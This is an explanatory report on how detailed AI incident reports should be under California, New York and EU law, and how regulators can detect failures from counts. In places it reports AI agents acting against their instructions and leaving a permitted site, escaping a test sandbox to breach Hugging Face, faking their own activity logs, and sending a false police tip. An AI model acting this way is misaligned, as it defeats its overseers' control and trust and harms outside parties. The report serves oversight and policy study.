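# How Detailed Incident Reports from Frontier AI Developers Should Be

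## What does the level of detail in an incident report mean?

An incident report is a notice, usually from a company to a public authority, that something has gone wrong with a product or process. Airlines, drug makers and nuclear operators have filed such reports for decades, and laws in California and the European Union now require developers of the most capable AI models to file similar ones. A report's level of detail is the share of the company's knowledge about an event that the report includes. This can range from a single number for a whole year to an account of which part of the system failed, how it failed, and what the other parts did meanwhile.

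Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. A single model can write software, answer medical questions and, when connected to tools such as a web browser, carry out long tasks as an "agent". Lawmakers define frontier developers mainly by the computing power used in training. California's SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and adds duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million (AGORA's unofficial copy of the law, *California SB 53*, 2025).

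There is less agreement on what an incident is. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), which compares reporting systems in nine American industries, includes both events that harmed someone and events that could have. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), limits the term to events that led to harm and uses "hazard" for events that plausibly could. A broad working definition covers any event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its authorised limits.

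A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. If an agent leaves its test environment and damages nothing, its escape is a near miss and, on the broad definition, also an incident. Some near misses are also precursors, minor events that involve some of the steps that could lead to a serious accident. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and less than 1% did major harm, so a reporting system limited to serious harm would have missed nearly all of them.

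A failure mode is a distinct way a system goes wrong. It can recur in incidents that look unrelated from outside. For example, the same gap in a web filter might let one agent download a file and another send out confidential data.

### Why regulators want reports

The most urgent use is emergency response. If an agent is still active on other people's computers, officials need to know within hours where it is and whom to warn, and they can wait for the explanation.

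Reports also help officials find failure modes that nobody has listed yet. Analysts look for a signal, a pattern that is unlikely to be chance and deserves investigation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues that a reporting system can uncover new sources of risk without a regulator having to name every harm in advance. That advantage depends on what the reports contain, because developers who can only tick boxes that officials drew up beforehand would have to record a new kind of failure as "other".

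Incident reports can also support enforcement, and a duty to report may change behaviour before officials take any action. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 finding by Kesari that mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general cut consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because it deterred careless practice. Finally, developers can learn from one another's failures if someone passes the lessons on.

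Learning from incidents and enforcing rules are conflicting goals. Wei and Heim found few systems that pursue both, because people who expect a fine have a reason to keep quiet. Detail makes the conflict worse, because another developer needs an exact account of the cause to avoid the same failure, but that account is also good evidence against the company that wrote it.

### One event at four levels

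In this invented example, a developer is testing how well an agent can find weaknesses in software. The agent is allowed to use only a short list of websites, but it reaches a public website that is not on the list and downloads a file.

An aggregate count is one total of events over a period, with no information on single events. The developer's entry for the quarter would be:

> Incidents, April to June: 7.

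The event is one of the seven incidents. A reader can't tell whether seven is many without a denominator, the amount of activity in which the incidents occurred. Seven incidents in a thousand test runs is a rate a thousand times higher than seven in a million.

A count by category splits the total, for example by model, type of harm or component. A component is a separable part of an AI system or its surroundings, such as the model version, its access to tools, the test environment or the monitor that checks its actions. The fixed list of categories is the taxonomy. With one category for each event, the entry becomes:

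> Incidents, April to June, by component. Test environment: 4. Monitor: 2. Model: 1.

An incident-level report is a separate record of one event, with its date, circumstances, consequences and known causes:

> On 14 May, during an internal security test, an agent built on an unreleased model reached a public website that was not on the permitted list and downloaded one file. Access lasted 11 minutes. The developer knows of no harm to outsiders. An engineer found the traffic in the log the next morning and closed the route. The cause was a configuration error in the test environment.

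A component-level report names the part that failed, how it failed and what other parts did:

> The test environment's web proxy, a program that passes on or blocks the agent's traffic, failed because it compared only the first address of each request with the permitted list. A page on a permitted site redirected the agent to a public site, and the proxy followed the redirect without checking the new address. The model had a written instruction to stay on permitted sites, and its working notes listed the public site as not permitted, but it sent 40 more requests by the same route. The monitor gave the traffic a suspicion score of 0.6, but staff receive alerts only from 0.8. Six other test environments use the same proxy. The proxy now checks every address in a chain of redirects.

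Reducing this last version to the incident-level one removes substantive findings as well as technical detail. "A configuration error in the test environment" suggests an infrastructure fault that an infrastructure fix would resolve. The longer record contains two further problems: a model that continued against its instructions and a monitor whose alarm threshold was too high for this traffic. It also gives other developers a reason to check how their own proxies handle redirects.

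The count by category also omits the date, the duration, the fact that the model was unreleased and the absence of harm. It leaves out the monitor's role because it records the event only under "test environment". Readers also can't tell how many faults caused the four events in that category. There could be one fault that recurred four times, four unrelated faults, or any of three combinations in between. One recurring fault would call for a single urgent repair, whereas four unrelated ones would suggest that the developer generally builds its test environments badly.

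The single total doesn't show changes in which components failed. If the next quarter had one test environment failure, six monitor failures and no model failures, the total would still be seven.

A regulator with component-level reports can calculate all the coarser figures if the reports use terms consistently, but no one can reconstruct the individual events from a total. A detailed report can still be inaccurate, because a company's first account of a cause is a hypothesis, however precise it is.

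### Counting components and explaining their failure

A count split by component is easy to confuse with a component-level report because both use the same technical vocabulary. The entry "Monitor: 2" places two events under a heading but leaves out what the monitors did. A regulator could replace the three headings with thirty, separating "alert threshold too high" from "monitor offline", and the result would still be a count. Finer headings carry more information, but someone must think of each one in advance, and an event with several causes still has to go under one heading or appear under several. A component-level report shows how the causes were connected: the proxy let the traffic through, the model continued, and the monitor's score stayed too low to alert anyone.

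A real reporting form can span more than one level of detail. The OECD framework of Perset and colleagues has 29 fields, of which seven are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's relation to the event, information on the submitter, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The system's name and version are optional, as are any link to the model or to the interaction of several AI systems, and the steps to reproduce the event. The framework has no separate field for a monitor or a test environment. A submitter can therefore complete the mandatory part without identifying any component, although they could name one in the free-text description. The framework is meant for anyone who wants to report, including users and affected people who could not know what happened inside the system. Frontier developers are obvious candidates for more detailed requests, since Perset and colleagues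 accept that policymakers may want to ask those with privileged access about causes.

### Threshold, deadline and readership

Governor Gavin Newsom of California requested the study by Bommasani and colleagues in September 2024, and according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, SB 53 seeks to implement its recommendations. The study sets out four choices that the designers of a reporting system must make:

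- which events to report;
- what information to report about them;
- who must report and who may;
- who receives information about individual events or aggregated statistics.

The level of detail in an incident report refers to what information the report includes. Disputes about the level of detail are often actually about which events trigger a report, when it is due, or who may read it.

The reporting threshold determines which events developers must report at all. A regulator can set a low threshold and require only brief reports, which gives it a count of every small anomaly, or set a high threshold and require detailed reports, which gives it a full account of each disaster. Many events fall below the threshold, so the question of detail never arises. The invented event probably would in California, where the definition of a "critical safety incident" mostly requires death, injury or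 catastrophic harm. Arnold and Llerena (2026) draw attention to the same gap in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, written after OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, in July 2026.

Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) favours voluntary channels for near misses and precursors, arguing that broad criteria for mandatory reporting would make serious events hard to find among trivial ones and discourage companies from sharing early warnings. The Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so it is arguing against a requirement that would apply to its own members. But the concern about volume has independent support from Bommasani and colleagues, who also recommend starting with a narrow, tightly defined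 set of harms and revising it as reports come in. Neither argument settles how much a developer should write about an event that meets the reporting threshold.

The deadline limits what a developer can know when it writes the report. The Frontier Model Forum warns that expecting a finished analysis of causes by the deadline will produce premature and unreliable reports. That is a sound objection to requiring a component-level report within days, but not to requiring one later. For severe incidents, Wei and Heim suggest reporting in phases, with a short notice soon after discovery and later amendments that add details and the results of the investigation.

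Who can read a report is a separate question from how much detail it contains. Under SB 53, a developer sends a report on an individual event to California's Office of Emergency Services. The report is exempt from the state's public-records law, and from 2027 the Office must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information. Two audiences can therefore receive different levels of detail about the same event. If a developer fears that attackers or competitors would exploit a published account of its faulty proxy, that can justify keeping the account from the public while giving it to a regulator in full. Bommasani and colleagues think companies can give sensitive commercial information to government at little risk, assuming the government keeps it secure.

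Their study also allows the level of detail to vary, with more supporting documents for more severe incidents. This would spare developers work on trivial cases. It would also leave the invented event with few supporting documents because it harmed nobody, even though it exposed three weaknesses that could matter in a more severe incident.

### From detection to action

Detail can be lost well before a regulator sees a report, because someone or something inside the company first has to notice the event. In the invented case, the monitor raised no alert, and the only evidence was in the traffic log. If the developer had deleted its logs overnight, there would have been no record of the event.

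Staff then write down what they found. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's guide, describes the sequence in the EU's voluntary code of practice for the most advanced models: track relevant information, document it, report it, and correct the problem. Internal records can become evidence in court, and Wei and Heim note that companies afraid of litigation may deliberately keep fewer of them. A regulator can still ask for detail that a company left out of its report, but detail the company never recorded is usually lost.

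Next the company compares the event with the threshold and, if the event qualifies, fills in the form. An engineer's ten pages may shrink to the "short and plain statement" that California's form requires. The investigation often continues after the company files. A California developer must report within 15 days of discovery. Under AGORA's text of the law, it "may" file an amended report if it learns more, but it doesn't have to, so a cause found in the third week can go unreported.

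Officials at the regulator read the report, sort it into a taxonomy and decide what to do. If an official codes the invented event as "test environment" and never returns to the text, the report only adds one to a count, however much detail the law required the developer to send. The Frontier Model Forum makes the related point that a mechanism for receiving reports does not by itself provide the capacity to act on them.

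How much detail an incident report needs depends on what an official wants to do with it. An official who wants to warn other developers about redirects needs the component-level record, with the first company's name removed. Fining a company requires evidence about that company and one event. A rising count of incidents may be enough to support a request for more inspectors.

Some reports should be passed on to other agencies or countries, and each transfer can lose more detail. Wei and Heim explain that reporting systems in nuclear power and other industries filter deliberately, so that only generally applicable lessons reach the international level. That international step barely exists for AI. In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) found no operational criteria for deciding when an incident calls for international coordination.

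## What must frontier AI developers report now?

In July 2025, only China and the European Union required developers of general-purpose AI to report incidents, according to Wei and Heim. California joined them when SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Such duties are still rare. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

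China's rules deal mainly with unlawful content. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, describes measures from 2023 that require providers to remove such content and report the incident to the authorities. It adds that these measures have no direct tie to catastrophic events. The American and European laws come closer to the failures that worry frontier safety researchers, and they differ widely in how much a developer has to write. In December 2026 the main duties compare as follows:

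| Law | Reporting threshold | Deadline | Required contents | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | Death, injury or catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception by a model outside a test for it | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Date; reasons the event qualifies; short statement; whether internal use was involved | Annual anonymised and aggregated report, from 2027 |
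| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Close to California's | 72 hours | Close to California's | Annual reports by a new oversight office |
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice (in force) | Death; serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breach | 2 to 15 days by type of harm; updates every 4 weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution | Nine items, including the chain of events, the model and a root cause analysis | No routine publication |
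| California SB 243, on companion chatbots (first reports from July 2027) | None; operators count every referral to a crisis service | Once a year | Number of referrals; protocols for users with suicidal thoughts | The data, on a state website |

### California's four fields

Developers file reports under SB 53 through an online portal run by California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The public can use it too, according to the agency's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The statute, as reproduced in the legal database Counsel Stack, requires the portal to collect the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a "critical safety incident", a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

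That makes it an incident-level report, though one that requires very little detail. It has no separate fields for the model's name or version, the cause, the safeguards that failed or the repair. A developer may put all of this in the statement, but a sentence such as "an agent left its test environment and damaged an outside company's server" would arguably satisfy the law. The Legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" in its findings, which appear in the Emerging Technology Observatory's copy of *California SB 53* (2025). A free-text statement is hard to reconcile with "standardized" reporting, since two companies could describe the same fault so differently that no analyst would think to compare their reports.

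If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Unlike the 15-day report, this first warning can go to a police force or another public safety agency instead of the Office of Emergency Services. The statute doesn't specify what the warning must contain, which seems reasonable because the recipient has to act on it at once and doesn't need a form.

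Large developers must also send the Office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These are due every three months, unless the developer tells the Office in writing that it will follow another reasonable schedule. The summaries could reveal something about internal testing, where most of the incidents that companies disclosed in 2026 happened. But the summaries cover what might happen, and the law does not require them to list what went wrong in the preceding quarter.

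Few people will read any of these documents in full. The Office must review incident reports from developers and may review those from the public. It or the Attorney General may pass reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. Everyone else has to wait for the annual report, which covers only incidents that the Office has reviewed and omits anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. Johnson (2025), a technology reporter at the news site CalMatters, expected that report to give some indication of whether AI can attack infrastructure or act without human direction, but noted that the public will not learn which models are responsible.

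If hardly any event of 2026 met the threshold, the state's first edition could report a total at or near zero, even though, by the Governor's account, dozens of AI models' escapes from test environments came to light that year. A reader who did not know the threshold might take that total for good news.

SB 53 also allows a federal reporting system to replace the state's. The Office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. A developer that declares its intent to follow the designated rules then complies with SB 53 by meeting them, even if they don't require it to report to California. State officials could therefore stop learning about individual incidents even if developers write as much as before.

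### New York's deadline and Illinois's audits

New York's legislators chose to keep RAISE close to California's SB 53. Both laws have the same core duties to publish a safety framework and report incidents to state officials, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). They also share a definition of catastrophic risk, according to a comparison by the accounting firm KPMG (2026). The definition includes helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and evading the control of the developer or user.

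The clearest difference between the New York and California laws is how quickly developers must report an incident. According to Eastgate Software, a vendor that summarises both laws for its customers, the deadline is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. It gives the maximum penalties as $3 million for repeat violations in New York and $1 million in California. A developer subject to both laws will probably write one report to meet the shorter deadline and send it to both states. The report would then arrive earlier than California requires, but engineers would have less time to establish the cause, and neither law would require the developer to follow up with more detail.

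Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. It requires an independent third party to audit each developer's safety practices, which no other American jurisdiction required at the time. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) treats the act as the third part of an apparently coordinated set, after California's transparency rules and New York's combination of incident reporting and an oversight office.

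An audit can make up for a report that lacks detail, because an auditor with access to a company's records may find events that never met a reporting threshold. This depends on who decides what the auditor examines. After the Hugging Face breach, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated with OpenAI's permission. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that they agreed not to assess how effective the company's safeguards were or how well it had repaired them. A component-level report would contain much the same information.

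*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and describes a consensus forming around published safety frameworks. These frameworks describe the precautions a company intends to take. To learn whether those precautions worked, officials still need reports of any failures.

### The nine items in the European code

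The text of the EU's AI Act is even less specific than SB 53. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones, to track, document and report "relevant information" about serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". Commitment 9 of the voluntary code of practice provides the detail, and the European Commission accepts the code as a way to show compliance with the Act.

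act legal's guide lists nine items that a signatory must report to the best of its knowledge. Seven belong in the initial report:

- the start and end dates;
- the harm and the people it affected;
- the chain of events that led to the incident;
- the model involved;
- the evidence of the model's involvement;
- what the provider has done or will do in response;
- what it recommends that the authorities do.

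The other two can follow later. The first is a root cause analysis, which must describe the model outputs that led to the incident and the factors behind those outputs, including the inputs and "any failures or circumventions" of safeguards against systemic risk. The second is any pattern connected to the incident that the provider found while monitoring the model, such as data on near misses.

This comes close to a component-level report. In the invented case of the agent that followed a redirect to a forbidden website, a developer answering these questions would have to explain the faulty proxy and the alarm threshold if it considered both to be safeguards against systemic risk. If it considered the proxy ordinary network equipment, it might mention the proxy only as a step in the chain of events.

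The near-miss item has a similar limitation. A provider supplies near-miss data only when it can reasonably connect the data to a serious incident that has already happened. The provider does not have to report a series of near misses that never leads to serious harm, although a warning would be easiest to act on at that stage.

The code balances speed and accuracy by requiring several reports on the same event. The first is due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The developer must then send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report with all the required information within 60 days of resolving it. A developer that omits a fact from its first report must therefore supply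 it later, whereas in California the amended report is optional. However, act legal would have expected the Commission's template to have a clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final.

Some of the code's provisions could reduce the detail in these reports. According to the guide, the level of detail must match the severity of the incident, and providers may group several similar incidents in one report if they meet the deadline for the earliest. Grouping saves effort when the same fault recurs. But it also lets the provider decide whether the incidents share a fault, and an outside analyst with separate records might have seen a difference.

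Signatories must keep their documentation for at least five years, which reduces the risk that logs are lost before anyone understands them. They must also monitor outside sources such as media reports and incident databases, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary, and give users and third parties a clear way to report incidents. The Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice.

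A separate duty in Article 73 of the Act covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. The European Commission published draft guidance and a template for it. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has since postponed its high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

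### The Hugging Face breach under two thresholds

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped an internal test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face's systems with stolen credentials. OpenAI did not have to file California's form, because the event fell below the state's reporting threshold.

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) that results in death or bodily injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk, which under the law involves a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The third is death or injury caused by loss of control of a model. The fourth is a model deceiving its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring. This counts only if the deception shows materially greater catastrophic risk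 and occurs outside a test designed to elicit it.

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The Office later told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the breach did not qualify because it caused no death, injury or catastrophic harm, and because the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. In the statute, that exclusion is part of the deception clause, so the absence of physical or catastrophic harm was probably the deciding reason.

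In late August, after the hearing, METR reported that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. The deception clause might have been worth reconsidering in light of that finding, though it might still fall short of a "materially increased" catastrophic risk. The case illustrates a weakness of any threshold that depends on facts about the cause, because a developer may have to finish its investigation before it knows whether it must report.

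Even a form as demanding as the European one would not have gotten California a report of this breach. The state and the public learned of it because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident because it gave several grounds for requiring a report. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. OpenAI had opposed it, but after the breach the company asked the state to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

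A high threshold also makes compliance hard to check. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that no frontier company's models met the law's thresholds when the Legislature passed it, and that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". A company that reports nothing may have had no reportable incident, or may have had one and not disclosed it.

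OpenAI did notify European officials of the same breach. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed this on 23 July, as EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene "buena colaboración" con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético* reported. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the discovery of the breach to 20 July, so the notification was apparently within the five days that the code allows for a serious cybersecurity breach. Regnier would not describe the notification's contents, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the nine items it covered. TVN24's *OpenAI i Anthropic muszą złożyć wyjaśnienia. UE reaguje na incydenty z AI* adds that Anthropic, whose models had entered three companies' systems during tests, also informed Brussels before going public, and that officials expected more details from both developers.

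Later cases suggest that Europe's reporting threshold is lower than California's but unclear. OpenAI's agents had also used a German wiki as a message board and targeted RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, cites a Commission spokesperson as saying that OpenAI had filed no formal report on RubyGems, and states that it had filed none on the wiki either. Nine days earlier, Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026) had suggested that OpenAI did report the wiki case, quoting Regnier as confirming that the Commission had received an incident report from the company. He did not say when the report had arrived, so he may have meant the July notification about Hugging Face.

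Euractiv infers that OpenAI reads "serious incident" narrowly, and notes that the Act does not make clear how severe an event must be. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, take a similar view of the law. They consider the Hugging Face breach reportable but warn that future incidents may not be. If they are right, the EU may not receive a report on the next escape, even though its reporting form is the most detailed of any of these regimes.

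A lawsuit of 16 November by California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents but told investigators of more than 80, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No court has tested the claim, and the larger figure is not a count of successful attacks. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Bonta also accused the company of failing to give detailed information on dozens of other incidents. The suit relies on the state's laws against public nuisance and unfair competition. If the allegation is right, the state learned of most of these incidents, even as a number, only because one incident was conspicuous enough to start an investigation.

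### Proposals for wider and faster reporting

Two days after Bonta sued, California published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommendations that its Government Operations Agency developed with four outside experts. CalMatters reports that the recommendations would expand safety incident reporting and cut the deadline for critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. The Governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), combines the wider reporting with emergency shutdown powers and independent testing at every stage of a model's development. None of this is law yet, but legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on "full incident reporting".

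The recommendations, as CalMatters lists them, concern which events developers report and how soon, and they add no new field to the form. California would therefore hear about more events, and sooner, but might never learn their causes. Compulsory updates like those in the European code could help provide that information.

In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Its definition of a critical safety incident resembles California's but omits most of the harm requirements. Even if no one was harmed, developers would have to report within 72 hours any unauthorised access to a model's weights, any loss of control of a model, and any case of a model deceiving its developer outside a test designed to elicit deception. The Hugging Face breach would very probably have been reportable under that definition.

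The bill's form, however, is even shorter than California's. It requires the date, the reason the incident qualifies and whether internal use was involved, and leaves anything else to later regulation. The bill gives officials no power to demand documents, so they could not require answers to follow-up questions. It would also override state rules on incident reporting, including those of California, New York and Illinois. Congress had not passed the bill by late November. If it became law as introduced, American officials would hear of many more incidents but might learn very little about each.

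Anthropic has circulated its own draft federal bill, the AEGIS Act. Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* describes mandatory tests with published findings, routine review by independent evaluators, and a government power to block a release that imminently risks killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The terms the company described do not include a duty to report incidents. Evaluators with regular access might still see internal incidents, but this is a weaker guarantee than requiring developers to report them by a deadline.

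The White House has used demands and guidance instead of legislation. In October 2026 its new Super Intelligence Force told developers that they must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, after Anthropic revealed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the Force then put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for companies to flag incidents. The next day the National Institute of Standards and Technology and two security agencies published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents (Hoefer, 2026).

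These practices set a far lower threshold than any of the laws. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the policies, controls or security measures meant to limit its task or preserve human oversight. It counts even if no one outside the company notices. A "control near miss" is an event that fell short of a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The definition excludes cases caused primarily by an adversary's instructions, such as text hidden in a web page that tells the agent to misbehave. Hoefer expects that accumulated reports of incidents and near misses can help the government tell a new class of failure from one that existing cybersecurity practice already handles.

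Under the practices, companies should also preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, reconstruct what the agents did, analyse the root cause and write an after-action report before they restart the system. A developer that did all this would have the material for a component-level report on every escape, including harmless ones. But developers have no legal duty to follow the practices, which only offer channels for sharing the results with the agencies.

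Shorter reporting deadlines do little when a developer is slow to discover an incident, as another of Anthropic's disclosures shows. A model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it about two months later, in late September, and the police heard of it in early October. SB 53's 15-day clock starts when the developer discovers the incident, so cutting it to 48 hours would have saved days at most.

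### A count required by law

California already has one AI law that requires operators to report a count. SB 243, which Newsom signed in October 2025, covers companion chatbots, programs that people talk to as they might to a friend. From 1 July 2027, each operator must report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times it referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year. It must also describe its protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. The reports can't include any information that identifies users, and the Office must publish the data on its website.

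The law does not require operators to describe any single conversation, which protects people at a very vulnerable moment. It also doesn't require a denominator, such as the number of users, so a high total might reflect a large audience, more distress among users or a more sensitive detector. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 1119, which requires independent child safety audits of chatbot operators, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. An auditor could investigate an unusual number at one company, but someone would first have to spot it in the totals.

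## What can a regulator detect from counts?

The number of incidents a developer reports will go up and down even when its models haven't changed. If a developer that usually reports about 400 incidents a quarter reports 412, the regulator has to decide whether something new is going wrong or the difference is chance. How well the regulator can tell depends on how finely the developer has split the total.

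### Chance variation in a total

The usual starting point is the Poisson model, which describes events that happen independently at a steady average rate. If the average is λ events a quarter, the probability of exactly k events is e^(−λ) λ^k / k!. The standard deviation, which measures how far a quarter's count typically strays from the average, is the square root of the average. If a developer averages 400 incidents a quarter, the standard deviation is 20, so about two thirds of its quarterly counts will fall between 380 and 420, and about 95% between 360 and 440.

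Factory engineers have used this kind of reasoning since the 1920s to decide when a production line needs attention. They plot the count for each period on a control chart, draw a line at the long-run average and add limits three standard deviations above and below it. A point outside the limits prompts an investigation. For the developer with 400 incidents a quarter, the limits are 340 and 460.

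Suppose a new failure mode causes 12 incidents a quarter. The total rises to about 412, and this increase of 0.6 standard deviations is well within ordinary variation. The count would cross the upper limit in roughly one of every hundred quarters.

Waiting for more data helps very little. An analyst could add up the excess over many quarters, because the excess grows in proportion to time while chance variation grows only with the square root of time. But the excess would take 25 quarters, or more than six years, to reach three standard deviations. By then there would be 300 extra incidents on top of an expected 10,000, with a standard deviation of 100. This assumes that officials know the true average and that it never changes. An official with only one earlier quarter for comparison is worse off, because chance affects both counts. The standard deviation of the difference is about 28, so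 the 12 extra incidents in a quarter amount to only 0.4 standard deviations.

A failure can be even harder to detect from annual totals, which are all the public will get from California. If the failure begins in October, it adds 12 incidents to a year's total of about 1,600, an increase of 0.3 standard deviations.

### Forty categories or eight hundred

Suppose instead that the developer sorts its incidents by component into 40 categories that average 10 incidents each per quarter, and that all 12 new incidents fall into one category. That category's count rises from 10 to 22. Its standard deviation is 3.2, so the excess is 3.8 standard deviations. The same 12 incidents are easier to detect because the random variation in the other 39 categories no longer obscures them. By the exact Poisson formula, a given category would reach 22 by chance about once in 1,400 quarters, so one of the 40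 would do so about once every nine years.

The developer could also split each component's count by model version. With 20 versions and 40 components, the table would have 800 cells, and 400 incidents would average 0.5 per cell. If the new failure affects one component of one version, a cell that usually holds one incident every two quarters would hold 12. Officials wouldn't need to wait for the end of the quarter, because at about one incident a week, the cell would hold five within five or six weeks.

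Fine categories produce false alarms. A cell that averages 0.5 incidents a quarter has a probability of about 0.00175 of reaching four or more by chance. With the alarm level set at four, 800 such cells would produce about 1.4 false alarms every quarter. Raising the level to five cuts this to about 0.14, or one false alarm every seven quarters. Lowering it to three would produce 11 or 12 a quarter, and an official who had only the table could not dismiss any of them without calling the developer.

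The three levels compare as follows if the new failure averages 12 incidents a quarter:

| Count | Usual average | With the new failure | Alarm level | False alarms per quarter | Chance of an alarm from the new failure in its first quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 400 | 412 | 461 | 0.0015 | about 1% |
| One of 40 categories | 10 | 22 | 20 | 0.14 | about 70% |
| One of 800 cells | 0.5 | 12.5 | 5 | 0.14 | over 99% |

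The 40 categories and the 800 cells give the same number of false alarms at these levels, so the finer table is better at catching this failure. It would still miss a failure mode that had occurred only three or four times, even if that failure mode were very serious.

These calculations assume that all 12 incidents are filed in the same category or cell. If the taxonomy has no category for the new failure, staff must file each incident under whichever one seems closest. If the 12 incidents end up in 12 different categories out of the 40, each of those counts rises from 10 to 11, or 0.3 standard deviations, which is too little to detect. In the table of 800 cells, with the alarm threshold set at four incidents, one extra incident in each of 12 cells would add only about 0.15 alarms on average.

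An "other" category helps if staff use it consistently. A jump in "other" from 10 to 22 would stand out as clearly as a jump in any named category, though officials would then have to ask the developer whether the 12 additional incidents had anything in common. But engineers under a deadline may well file an incident under a familiar category rather than admit they don't know what happened.

### Comparing one model with the rest

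Officials may have reports on many models without knowing how much people use each one. Drug regulators have the same problem, and one of their methods avoids it by comparing proportions. In *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) developed this method using the UK's database of suspected side effects. The ratio divides the share of a drug's reports that concern a particular reaction by the same share for the other drugs.

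The method applies directly to AI models. Suppose a regulator holds 1,000 reports, 60 of them about one model. Twelve of those 60 (20%) describe agents that got past a web filter. Of the 940 reports on all other models, 10 (about 1.06%) describe the same failure. The proportional reporting ratio is 20 divided by 1.06, or about 19.

A high ratio can rest on only one or two reports, so Evans and colleagues required at least three cases, as well as a ratio of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from those expected if the model and the failure were unrelated. In the example it is about 94. *Multivariate generalized mixed-effects models for screening multiple adverse drug reactions* gives the formula for the expected count: all reports on the model, times all reports of the failure, divided by the total number of reports. In the example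 that is 60 × 22 / 1,000, or about 1.3 reports, compared with the 12 received.

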